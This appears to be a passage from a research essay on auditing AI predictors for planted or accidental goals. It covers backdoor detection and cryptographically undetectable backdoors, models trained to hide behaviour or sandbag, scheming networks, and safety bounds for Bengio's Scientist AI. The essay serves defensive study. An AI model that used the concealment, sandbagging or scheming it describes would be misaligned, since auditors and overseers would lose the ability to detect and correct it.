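A detection rate measured on planted goals may not apply to accidental ones, which may be harder to find, partly because planting can leave traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first five tokens revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

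Mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the planting less effective. This may partly explain why AuditBench's models trained on a mixture of conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. The method also requires a version of the network from before the planting. If a goal arose while an inference network was learning everything else, there would be no clean version to subtract.

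Planted goals may also be more localized than accidental ones. The behaviors in AuditBench come from adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Planted behaviors are also easy to put into words, because somebody described them before planting them. A run succeeds when a guess matches that description. An accidental preference might have no short description. If a network favored a mixture of outcomes that people have never thought of as one thing, ten guesses in plain English would probably all be wrong.

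A preference that arose by accident might, however, be easier to find than a planted one, because planters can train a model to hide its behavior. This training works, since success rates on AuditBench were lower when concealment was stronger. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, which learned to underperform directly and so never had to reason about it in words that an auditor could read. The detection rate for planted goals is therefore not a reliable upper bound on the rate for accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with behaviors planted in many ways, since nobody knows which way is the most realistic.

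Researchers could also avoid the artifacts of planting a backdoor by testing detection methods on models with nothing planted in them. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* evaluates probes on an ordinary Llama model in situations where it behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading. However, a model that deceives in a staged situation doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal.

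For inference networks, it might be better to let goals develop in training than to plant them, and then to label the networks that have them. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied learned to head for the corner without anyone planting that tendency, and Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training could favor learners that influenced their own data. Researchers could train many small inference networks under similar pressure, for example by keeping the copies whose reports led to the fewest repairs. If the problem is small enough to test every possible query, they could establish from behavior alone which networks had acquired a preference. A second team that hadn't seen those results would then look for the preferences inside the networks. The selection would still be artificial, but nobody would have chosen how the networks represent their preferences.

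### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some planted behavior can't be found by any efficient detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A backdoored alarm network could give the false report of 0.24 only when the machine's maintenance record contains a valid signature. A tester who could only give the network inputs and see its outputs would practically never produce a valid signature, and so couldn't distinguish this network from a clean one.

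Access to the weights doesn't always help detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for a family of learning methods based on random features, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can insert a backdoor that is undetectable even with access to the weights and the training data. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution.

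The theorems rule out an efficient method that would detect every backdoor in every network, but they don't show that goals are undetectable in typical networks. They assume a planter who holds a secret, wants to hide something, and controls either the model or the random numbers that go into it. Ordinary training has no such planter. It adjusts the weights to lower a penalty for wrong probabilities, and being hard to inspect does not lower that penalty.

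*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of this contrast precise. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

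Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the secret rule was that the number in a certain position had to be at least 512. The backdoored models applied this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and separate models trained to recover it reached 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models then scored about 50 percent on new sequences, which is chance. The backdoored models still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, because they had memorized the examples without learning the rule.

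By analogy, an accidental goal should depend on conditions that training can learn, which makes cryptographic concealment very unlikely. The proof doesn't establish this, because it covers only rules present in the training labels, and an accidental preference might appear only on inputs that training never included. The proof also assumes the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and it concerns working out the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen a distorted report about type K has no examples to learn from.

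Removing a planted behavior may be easier than detecting it. Kaneko cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them first. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found in practice that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance on that test in every underperforming model. This training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

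An operator who retrained an inference network in this way would need evidence that the retrained network has no preference, but would no longer need to know whether the original had one. Taylor and colleagues could check their result because they could use the password to see what each model was capable of. They also found that training a model on tests where it was already doing its best did not restore its performance on the others. Retraining an inference network on problems small enough to solve exactly may fail for the same reason. If the network distorts its answers only on larger problems, its answers to the small ones are already right, and the retraining would have nothing to correct.

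## Can the record of training show when internal search appears?

Comparing a network's activations before and after researchers plant a behavior can reveal what they planted. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which could allow the same comparison for a goal that arose by accident. If the goal formed between two checkpoints, the earlier one is a version of the network without it.

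A new mechanism may also be easier to see while it forms. In a finished network, a search for reports that prevent repairs would share weights with everything else the network had learned. But it might account for much of what changed in the network during the few thousand training steps in which it developed. Checkpoints from before and after those steps would also differ in whatever else the network learned in between, so comparing them works best when they are close together.

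### What to record

Checkpoints are the most useful record to keep, because investigators can later compute most other measures from them, including ones nobody had thought of during training.

Investigators should record the penalty separately for each kind of query, because the average penalty, like the average divergence from the exact posterior, can hide a distortion confined to type K machines. They can also track how well a probe decodes future repairs from the activations, fitting a new probe at each checkpoint in case the network's encoding has changed. At the same checkpoints, they can repeat the paired test, querying the network about the same machine under different repair rules. If the answers agreed at step 40,000 and differed at step 41,000, the investigators would know to compare those two checkpoints.

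These measures only help investigators who know what to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is more general. It measures how little freedom the weights have to change without increasing the loss, which is the average penalty that training minimizes. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks with ε as

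V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. For example, take a network with a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the range of acceptable weights is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold but the second only tenfold.

A low local learning coefficient (LLC) means that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, so the network is in effect simpler than its number of weights suggests. Researchers estimate the LLC by randomly varying the weights near a checkpoint, with a bias towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A change in the LLC suggests that the network's internal structure has changed, but it doesn't show what has formed or whether it is harmless.

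### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence of planning that develops during training comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search program. Their best general design runs three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solved 99 percent of the ordinary test levels. When the researchers made such networks wait for a few steps at the start of a level, their success rate on harder levels rose by about 5 percent, although waiting gave them no new information. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. A network that plans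 would be expected to benefit from extra time, but a network that repeats some other computation could benefit too.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and looked for its plan by fitting probes to its activations at each square of the maze. The probes could predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They then used the probes to write different plans into the network. In 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, editing the last layer made the network take the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random edits. Edits to the route of a box worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random edits.

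They also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The network solved none of these immediately but solved most after waiting several steps. The plans that the probes decoded generally became more accurate as the network waited.

The network can create its own waiting time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that the network sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box. Its plan changed about 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait six steps eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles.

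Having a plan is weaker evidence of an inner optimizer than choosing between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several plans and picked the best, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by a team with several of the same members, reports a mechanism in the same network that does much of this comparing and choosing. In its account, the network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. After the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

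Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on the activations that hold these paths. Erasing what those activations had stored from earlier moves lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the remaining activations. They found the same structures in four other networks they examined, and conclude that the network is an inner optimizer. The path activations don't represent the penalty for each move, although that penalty was part of the reward. The network still tends to choose short paths because they connect to the target sooner. A preference can therefore come from how a search runs, even if the search doesn't score options by it.

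### When the plans appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint they fitted new probes and counted how many more levels the network solved if it first waited five steps. The plans became readable early in training, and the benefit from waiting appeared over the same period. The plans improved only slightly after that.

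In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues similarly found that most of the benefit from waiting developed within the first 70 million steps. After 200 million steps, the benefit stayed about the same on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suspect that the network had become better at deciding for itself when to take extra time. An investigator who tracked only the benefit on medium levels might have concluded that the network was planning less.

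These records show roughly when planning appeared, but they are weaker evidence that the readable plans caused the improvement. Many things improve together early in training, so two can easily be correlated across checkpoints without one causing the other. Repeating the edits at every checkpoint would test this better by showing when the plans began to control the moves. As in the maze study, the investigators also knew what to look for.

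### Stages in transformers

The LLC can reveal changes that nobody has described in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked it in a small language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC briefly leveled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

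| Training steps | What developed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Predicting common longer phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it |

The last two rows describe the two halves of a mechanism called an induction circuit. Its parts had started to exchange information in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what it attended to. The LLC also fell during the third stage, so a new mechanism doesn't always make a network more complex by this measure. The researchers found no significant change in a fifth stage. Training runs from other random starting points had similar stages.

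Each stage needed its own investigation, so the LLC is more useful for deciding where to look than for identifying a goal. A network like the Predictor would learn many things in training, and almost all the changes would presumably be harmless.

### Solutions that replace each other

A network can also switch from one method of inference to another. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on problems that each had a hidden linear rule. Each transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples and predicted the next value. The training data contained a fixed number of different rules.

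These problems have two natural solutions. If the rule must be one of those in the training data, the best prediction averages those rules, weighted by how well each fits the examples. If the rule could be any draw from a normal distribution, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line. Both methods are exact Bayesian inference under different priors. "Non-Bayesian" in the title means only that the network departs from the prior that its training data define.

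When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved as if those were the only rules that existed. With many more, it moved towards ridge regression and did well on new rules, though this kept it from fully minimizing its training loss. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training data pushed the network towards the rules it had seen when there were fewer rules than this threshold, and towards ridge regression when there were more. If a tester compared a network trained above the threshold with the exact posterior for its training data, they would find a mismatch unrelated to any preference.

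The method can also change during training. In smaller transformers trained on up to 1,024 rules, predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Quadrupling the number of rules roughly doubled the training time before this reversal. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain the same reversal as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and support this explanation with measurements of the LLC.

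A formula from Bayesian learning theory shows how such a trade-off can change. After n examples, the theory favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The complex solution has the lower total only after about 20,000 examples. A mechanism that improves accuracy only slightly could therefore appear late in training. However, the formula applies to ideal Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues say its general connection to ordinary training is not yet understood.

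### A certificate for one checkpoint

Suppose an inference network learns from the inspection records of 500 types of machine. Early in training, it uses a fault rate of 0.1 for any unfamiliar type, so after an alarm it reports a 1/3 probability of a fault. Later it learns to treat every machine as one of the 500, and the unfamiliar machine most closely matches a type with a fault rate of 0.05. The network now reports 0.191, and the operator doesn't order the repair. Its training loss may have fallen throughout, because its predictions for the 500 types kept improving. This change doesn't involve a goal, but testing the earlier checkpoint on unfamiliar machines would mislead us about how the later one behaves.

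Hoogland and colleagues observed this kind of decline in a transformer trained on linear regression. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the transformer kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from unusually large ones.

A certificate that a network has no goals should therefore specify the exact weights it covers. If the operator continues training, even on ordinary inspection records, the certificate may no longer be valid. Repeating a full audit at every checkpoint would take a lot of resources, but the operator could run the less demanding tests throughout training and repeat the full audit before using a new version.

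### What a quiet record leaves open

A record with no sudden changes is only weak evidence that no search or preference developed, because the mechanism may have formed gradually. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models and only large-scale changes to be visible in the LLC. A preference about type K machines would probably be too small to be visible there.

The loss can also stay flat while a mechanism forms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) models a transformer with two numbers that control attention. One sets how strongly an early layer attends to the previous symbol. The other sets how strongly a later layer attends to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The loss hardly changes while both numbers are close to zero, then drops sharply when they reach about 1, so in this model the numbers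 could grow for some time before anyone watching the loss noticed.

If a preference develops together with the basic ability to answer, there may be no checkpoint that has the ability without the preference. Investigators then could not isolate the preference by subtracting one checkpoint from another, however many they had saved.

To measure how strongly a training record with no sign of a goal supports the claim that the network has none, researchers could adapt the planting experiment from the previous section and introduce the goals at a secret step partway through training. Some of the other networks would start learning a harmless new skill at the same step. The auditors would see only the training records and would have to say which networks had acquired a goal, and when.

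### Learning from rewards and from fixed data

The Sokoban timeline may not apply to inference networks. The Sokoban network was trained by reinforcement learning, so plans that solved more levels earned more reward, and the network's own moves determined which positions it learned from. An inference network trained on a fixed dataset gets no reward for the effects of its answers, and its answers don't change the data. It may still learn to search, but the Sokoban records can't show when that would happen.

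Guez and colleagues also trained their networks to imitate an expert's moves. The larger network again did better on new levels, but this comparison measured only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves, so it doesn't show whether they learned to plan.

A more informative experiment would train three copies of the Sokoban network from the same starting weights and on the same levels. The first would learn from rewards and the second from a fixed set of expert moves. The third would learn to give probabilities for statements such as "this box can still reach a target", with the correct answers coming from a program that solves the puzzle. The third copy matters because the second might learn to plan by copying an expert who plans. Researchers would save checkpoints of all three and look for the path mechanism in each. Because the copies would learn at different speeds, researchers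 should compare both the training step at which the mechanism appears and the copy's accuracy at that point.

If all three copies developed the mechanism at similar levels of accuracy, the puzzle itself would probably favor search, and the existing Sokoban records would be a better guide to inference networks. If only the first copy developed it, relying on those records would lead us to overestimate how readily search appears without rewards.

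The third copy could also help separate search from preference. The researchers could state in each query what the answer will trigger, such as removing the box if the reported probability is below 0.5. They could then see whether the answers ever start to depend on that consequence and, if so, how long after the search appeared.

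## What does the training objective guarantee?

Even if an inference network learns to search, its training objective might keep the search from serving any preference about the world. After an alarm, the alarm network's average penalty is lowest when it reports exactly 1/3, whatever the repair rule. A preference that moved the report away from 1/3 would raise the penalty, so a network that reaches the minimum has no preference that affects this answer.

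Bengio and colleagues apply the same argument to every query. They require an objective J that is zero if the Predictor always gives the exact posterior and positive otherwise. The prior and the data determine the exact posterior, so the effects of an answer play no part in calculating it. A perfectly trained Predictor would therefore have no goal that shapes its answers.

Real networks don't reach the minimum penalty. Reporting 0.24 instead of 1/3 adds 0.022 to the penalty, so a network whose average penalty after an alarm is within 0.001 of the minimum could still report 0.24 after 4.5 percent of alarms. On hard questions, developers can't tell how close a network is to the minimum, because the minimum depends on the exact posterior, which they don't know.

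The objective also does little to prevent errors on queries that are rare in training. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that safety-relevant queries, such as those from the guardrail, receive at least a fixed share of the training weight. At a share of 1 percent, an error of 0.022 on every one of these queries would still add only 0.00022 to the average penalty.

### When the exact posterior is the problem

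A network can reach the minimum and still serve someone else's goal. Suppose that the only evidence about how often machines have faults is a technician's records, and that the technician may have doctored them to avoid repairs. If the records are honest, the probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.2. If they are doctored, it is 1/3. A posterior that considers the records 70 percent likely to be honest gives

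0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.24

A perfectly trained network would report this number, and the operator would not order the repair, which is what a dishonest technician would want.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. They add that giving such agents more probability makes the guardrail more cautious, because the posterior then assigns more probability to harm. In the example, raising the probability of doctored records to 50 percent raises the report to 0.267, and the operator orders the repair. But this works only if the prior and the data give the hidden agent enough weight. Their analysis excludes attacks in which someone selects the data to steer the posterior.

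Fixed data may also be insufficient to answer causal questions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the proposal in general, objects that no amount of data about associations can identify the right causal model without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replies that some assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. The objection matters for the guardrail because it has to estimate the effects of releasing an answer. If two causal models fit the data equally well, the exact posterior weights them in the same ratio as the prior.

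The guardrail also checks answers one at a time. Suppose it releases any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1. If the effects add up, 50 such answers could raise the probability of harm from 1 percent to almost 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that a guardrailed exact posterior would add only an acceptable amount of risk over its whole deployment, and say that developers must check this assumption for each kind of harm.

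Given this assumption, they argue that the Predictor becomes safe in the limit as training brings it closer to the posterior. But developers have to stop training at some point, so they also need an argument about networks that still make errors.

### Relabeling the future

That argument uses consequence-invariance, which Bengio and colleagues define through relabelings of possible futures. A permitted relabeling swaps possible worlds without changing the past or any prior probability. For example, it might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet, and adjust everything that depends on the coin.

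Suppose that a machine has already sounded its alarm, and a coin toss will decide whether the operator repairs above 0.25 or below it. Turning heads into tails exchanges the two rules but doesn't affect whether the machine has a fault. The definition then has three versions:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabeling never changes its answers. Here, it must report the same probability of a fault under both rules.
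- An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives every predictor the same score as its relabeled counterpart.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if each update is exactly as likely as the corresponding update between the relabeled counterparts.

For a predictor, this is the paired test described earlier. A network that prevents repairs reports 0.24 if the operator repairs above 0.25 and 1/3 if the operator repairs below it, so it fails the test. Its relabeled counterpart reports 1/3 under the first rule and 0.24 under the second, which causes a repair both times. Each network gives one correct report and one false one. An objective that measures only accuracy scores them the same if both rules come up equally often. An objective with a bonus for avoided repairs scores the first network higher, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

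The exact posterior is consequence-invariant because it is a ratio of prior probabilities, which relabeling preserves, and the data are past events, which relabeling does not change. But some bad predictors are consequence-invariant too. Bengio and colleagues mention predictors that give the same answer to every query. In the alarm example, a network that reports 0.24 after every alarm, whatever the repair rule, also satisfies the definition.

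A partly trained network will almost certainly violate the definition, because its errors won't be perfectly symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariance only of the objective and the training process. But training could meet this requirement even if every network it produced had a preference, for example if half of all training runs produced networks that prevent repairs and the other half produced networks that cause them.

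The requirement does prevent training from systematically favoring one of the two. If the random starting networks are also symmetrical, and relabeling connects 1,000 non-overlapping kinds of network, then each kind can come from at most one training run in a thousand. The requirement gives no such protection against a dangerous kind of network that relabeling leaves unchanged.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes two practical conditions. During training, the Predictor must not both affect the world and be affected by it, as it would if its errors on real events fed back into its weights. Training must also not reward it for effects it only expects, such as reducing its future errors by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

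To help meet these conditions, Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective with two parts. One part fits explanations to past data. The other trains predictions about the future from those explanations, but can't change the explanations. They haven't shown that this construction meets their formal definition, and they say compliance is hard to certify from a network's answers.

### Steering a random walk

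The counter from the earlier discussion of self-fulfilling forecasts shows how much the definition rules out. The counter moves up with whatever probability the Predictor reports, which is between 1/4 and 3/4. Let b(z) be the reported probability minus 1/2 when the counter is at z. A positive b pushes the counter up and a negative b down.

One permitted relabeling exchanges up and down everywhere. It turns "up from 3" into "down from −3", so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

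b(−z) = −b(z)

and therefore b(0) = 0. The table shows the push that four Predictors might exert at different positions.

| Predictor | −7 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Steers to 5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| Steers to 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Steers to 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Yes |

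A Predictor can pass the test and still have a goal in any ordinary sense. One that steers the counter to 0 passes, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. One that steers it to the nearer of 5 and −5 also passes, because the relabeling doesn't change the counter's distance from 0.

More symmetries give more protection. If the positions form a circle and the counter starts at a random one, every rotation is a permitted relabeling, so no consequence-invariant Predictor can favor a particular position. But a relabeling that swapped "fewer repairs" and "more repairs" would also have to preserve the probabilities of everything connected with repairs, including budgets and accidents. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries people can express as queries, but they do not analyze how many that is.

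### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns dangerous Predictors. The designers choose a harmful event H and a limit on acceptable risk. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than that limit, compared with giving no answers. These log-odds are calculated from the exact posterior.

Bengio and colleagues then divide all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, J. Two numbers determine the bound:

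- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training is in the band times the dangerous share of that band. Each dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell and the band probabilities sum to one, so the probability of a dangerous Predictor is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

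In the following example, C_bad is 100.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest possible share after training | Probability that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Low | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

R_shell is one in a million, so by the theorem the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. Using the last column as well would lower the bound to about 1 in 56,000. An appendix to the paper gives a sharper bound of this kind, which treats each band separately.

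The algebra does not use consequence-invariance, so it would work for any property of a Predictor, such as a preference for even digits. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach a kind of Predictor that had zero probability at the start. If the second condition holds and there are finitely many bands, some finite C_bad always exists, because no share can exceed 100 percent. In the table, a C_bad of one billion would cover every possible training process, but the bound would be 1,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell.

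The two factors correspond to Bengio and colleagues' reasons for optimism. R_shell should be small because coordinated errors are rare, and C_bad should be small because there is no training signal for them. Training can still favor dangerous Predictors by accident if they tend to share some feature that affects the optimizer, such as how steeply the loss changes nearby.

A small bound would still allow harmless goals. A network can also be dangerous without any preference, if a mistaken assumption leads it to underestimate harm repeatedly. Evidence about danger therefore isn't automatically evidence about goals, or vice versa, though an operator may care more about danger.

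### Counting errors or counting networks

In his 2025 talk, Bengio uses Go to illustrate how rare goal-directed predictors are. If one move in 100 is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent and a game takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The paper's mental-health chatbot example extends this calculation to 10,000 independent errors, which have a probability of 10^−20,000.

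Go programs win such games routinely because their training rewards winning. LawZero's training provides no comparable reward for causing harm, which is an important difference. But one method of evaluating positions can produce all 100 good moves, so a Go program doesn't have to get lucky 100 times. Similarly, one internal goal or altered assumption could cause all the errors in the chatbot example.

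The paper's appendix has a more careful version of the count. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each query. Harm requires an unusually large part of the arrow's squared length to lie along m of those dimensions. If the arrow points in a random direction, the average part is m/d. Suppose that this is 1 percent and that danger requires 5 percent. The appendix bounds the probability of danger by

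exp(−(d/2) × [0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99)])

where the expression in square brackets is about 0.041.

| Dimensions, d | Bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | About 10^−9,000 |
| 10,000 | About 10^−90 |
| 100 | 13% |

The result therefore depends heavily on how many independent ways the network can be wrong. Changing an assumption about type K machines shifts every answer about them together, so it counts as closer to one independent way of being wrong than to thousands.

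Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say the bound can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, in which a Predictor can change a lot while its loss stays about the same. They call this uneven geometry anisotropy. Their argument therefore requires that harmful errors raise the loss substantially. If they do, dangerous Predictors will be far from the posterior, and the estimate based on random directions will be reasonable or even pessimistic. This condition is plausible for large errors on safety-relevant queries, but less plausible for a report that has to move only from 1/3 to 0.24.

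There is also evidence that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews work by Pérez and others showing that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. If one addition to an otherwise accurate network could cause all 10,000 errors, and describing that addition took 100 bits, this rule would suggest a share nearer to 2^−100, or about 10^−30, than to 10^−20,000. That share is still tiny, but training would have to multiply it by a far smaller factor for it to matter.

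Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. A scheming network would answer accurately in training so that it could pursue some other goal after deployment. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so one might argue that schemers vastly outnumber honest networks and that training will probably produce a schemer. But by the same reasoning, networks would never learn to generalize, because most functions that fit a set of training examples are wrong about new ones. In practice, trained networks often get new examples right. Counting the possible goals or patterns of error doesn't show how often training produces each one.

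### Does training choose at random?

C_bad would be close to 1 if training chose at random among networks with the same loss. One way to make this precise is to suppose that training samples the weights θ with probability proportional to

ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the distribution of weights at initialization and L is the total loss. This is also a Bayesian posterior, but over the network's weights, whereas the Predictor's target is a posterior over statements about the world. In a loss band of width Δ, the second factor varies by at most a factor of e^Δ, so C_bad could be as low as e^Δ. A narrow band would make this almost 1.

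In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider this hypothesis useful for intuition but probably false for real networks. The evidence suggests it is partly right. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared how often gradient descent arrives at a function with the estimated probability of getting that function from random weights that fit the training data. The two correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

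In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until one classified all the training examples correctly, a method called Guess and Check. With at most 32 training examples, the resulting networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. Other researchers, using more data and a method from molecular physics, had found that typical low-loss networks did about as well as trained ones.

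Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how accurate a typical network is on new images if it gets every training image right. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical random network | Trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
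| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The difference generally shrank with more data across three designs and two sets of images, but for a deeper network on the digits, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images.

All the networks in each row of this table have perfect training accuracy, so they belong to the same band by that measure. Gradient descent strongly favored networks that also did well on new images, though nothing in training measured this. Networks become so rare as accuracy on new images rises above the typical level that random sampling would almost never find one as good as those gradient descent produced. Training can therefore make a property far more common within a band without any direct signal for it.

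The property in this case was desirable, and the experiment doesn't show that training would do the same for dangerous networks. The shrinking difference is also mildly encouraging for LawZero, which plans to use far more data than 600 images. But the networks were small and unusual, and a strong correlation like the one Mingard and colleagues found is weak evidence about functions too rare to appear in their runs, which would include any dangerous ones.

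### Trying to measure the two factors

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. One difficulty is that R_shell refers to networks with random weights, almost none of which have a low loss. As Peleg and Hein note, a random function classifies n yes-or-no examples correctly with probability 1/2^n, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples. No feasible sample of random networks would include one that did well on a Predictor's entire training data. But R_shell has to cover the dangerous share of such networks, because training is supposed to end among them.

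Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many configurations a system has at each energy level. Pakman and colleagues used one such method, which changes a few weights at a time and makes returns to frequently visited accuracy levels less likely, so that it also reaches rare ones. Their largest network had about 152,000 weights, and with 600 training images one estimate took up to 645 hours on several graphics processors. Another suggested method adds noise to gradient descent to sample from the posterior over weights, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this requires unrealistically long runs.

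The paper also proposes a protocol for falsifying the claim that R_shell is small. Developers would measure the loss of many randomly initialized and many trained networks, then search for dangerous Predictors in the loss bands where training tends to end. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, so Bengio and colleagues say that certification needs a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling.

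The claim that dangerous networks are rare in a band is also hard to refute, because a targeted search can find a thousand of them even when they are an astronomically small share of the band. To estimate the share, developers would also need to know how much the search favored dangerous networks.

A more direct test would be to train many Predictors from different random starts, on a problem small enough to solve exactly, and count the dangerous ones. This would measure the probability that the theorem bounds. If 5 out of 100 runs produced a dangerous Predictor, C_bad × R_shell would probably have to be at least about 2 percent, allowing for chance. If none did, the probability could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Experiments can therefore test for a common problem, but only theory can support probabilities like 10^−20,000.

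For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks with similar losses to see whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's internal state predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, training could accidentally favor dangerous networks through these signals. The planting experiment described earlier could supply the dangerous examples, although planting might leave traces that make those networks easier to predict.

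### When the network knows more than it reports

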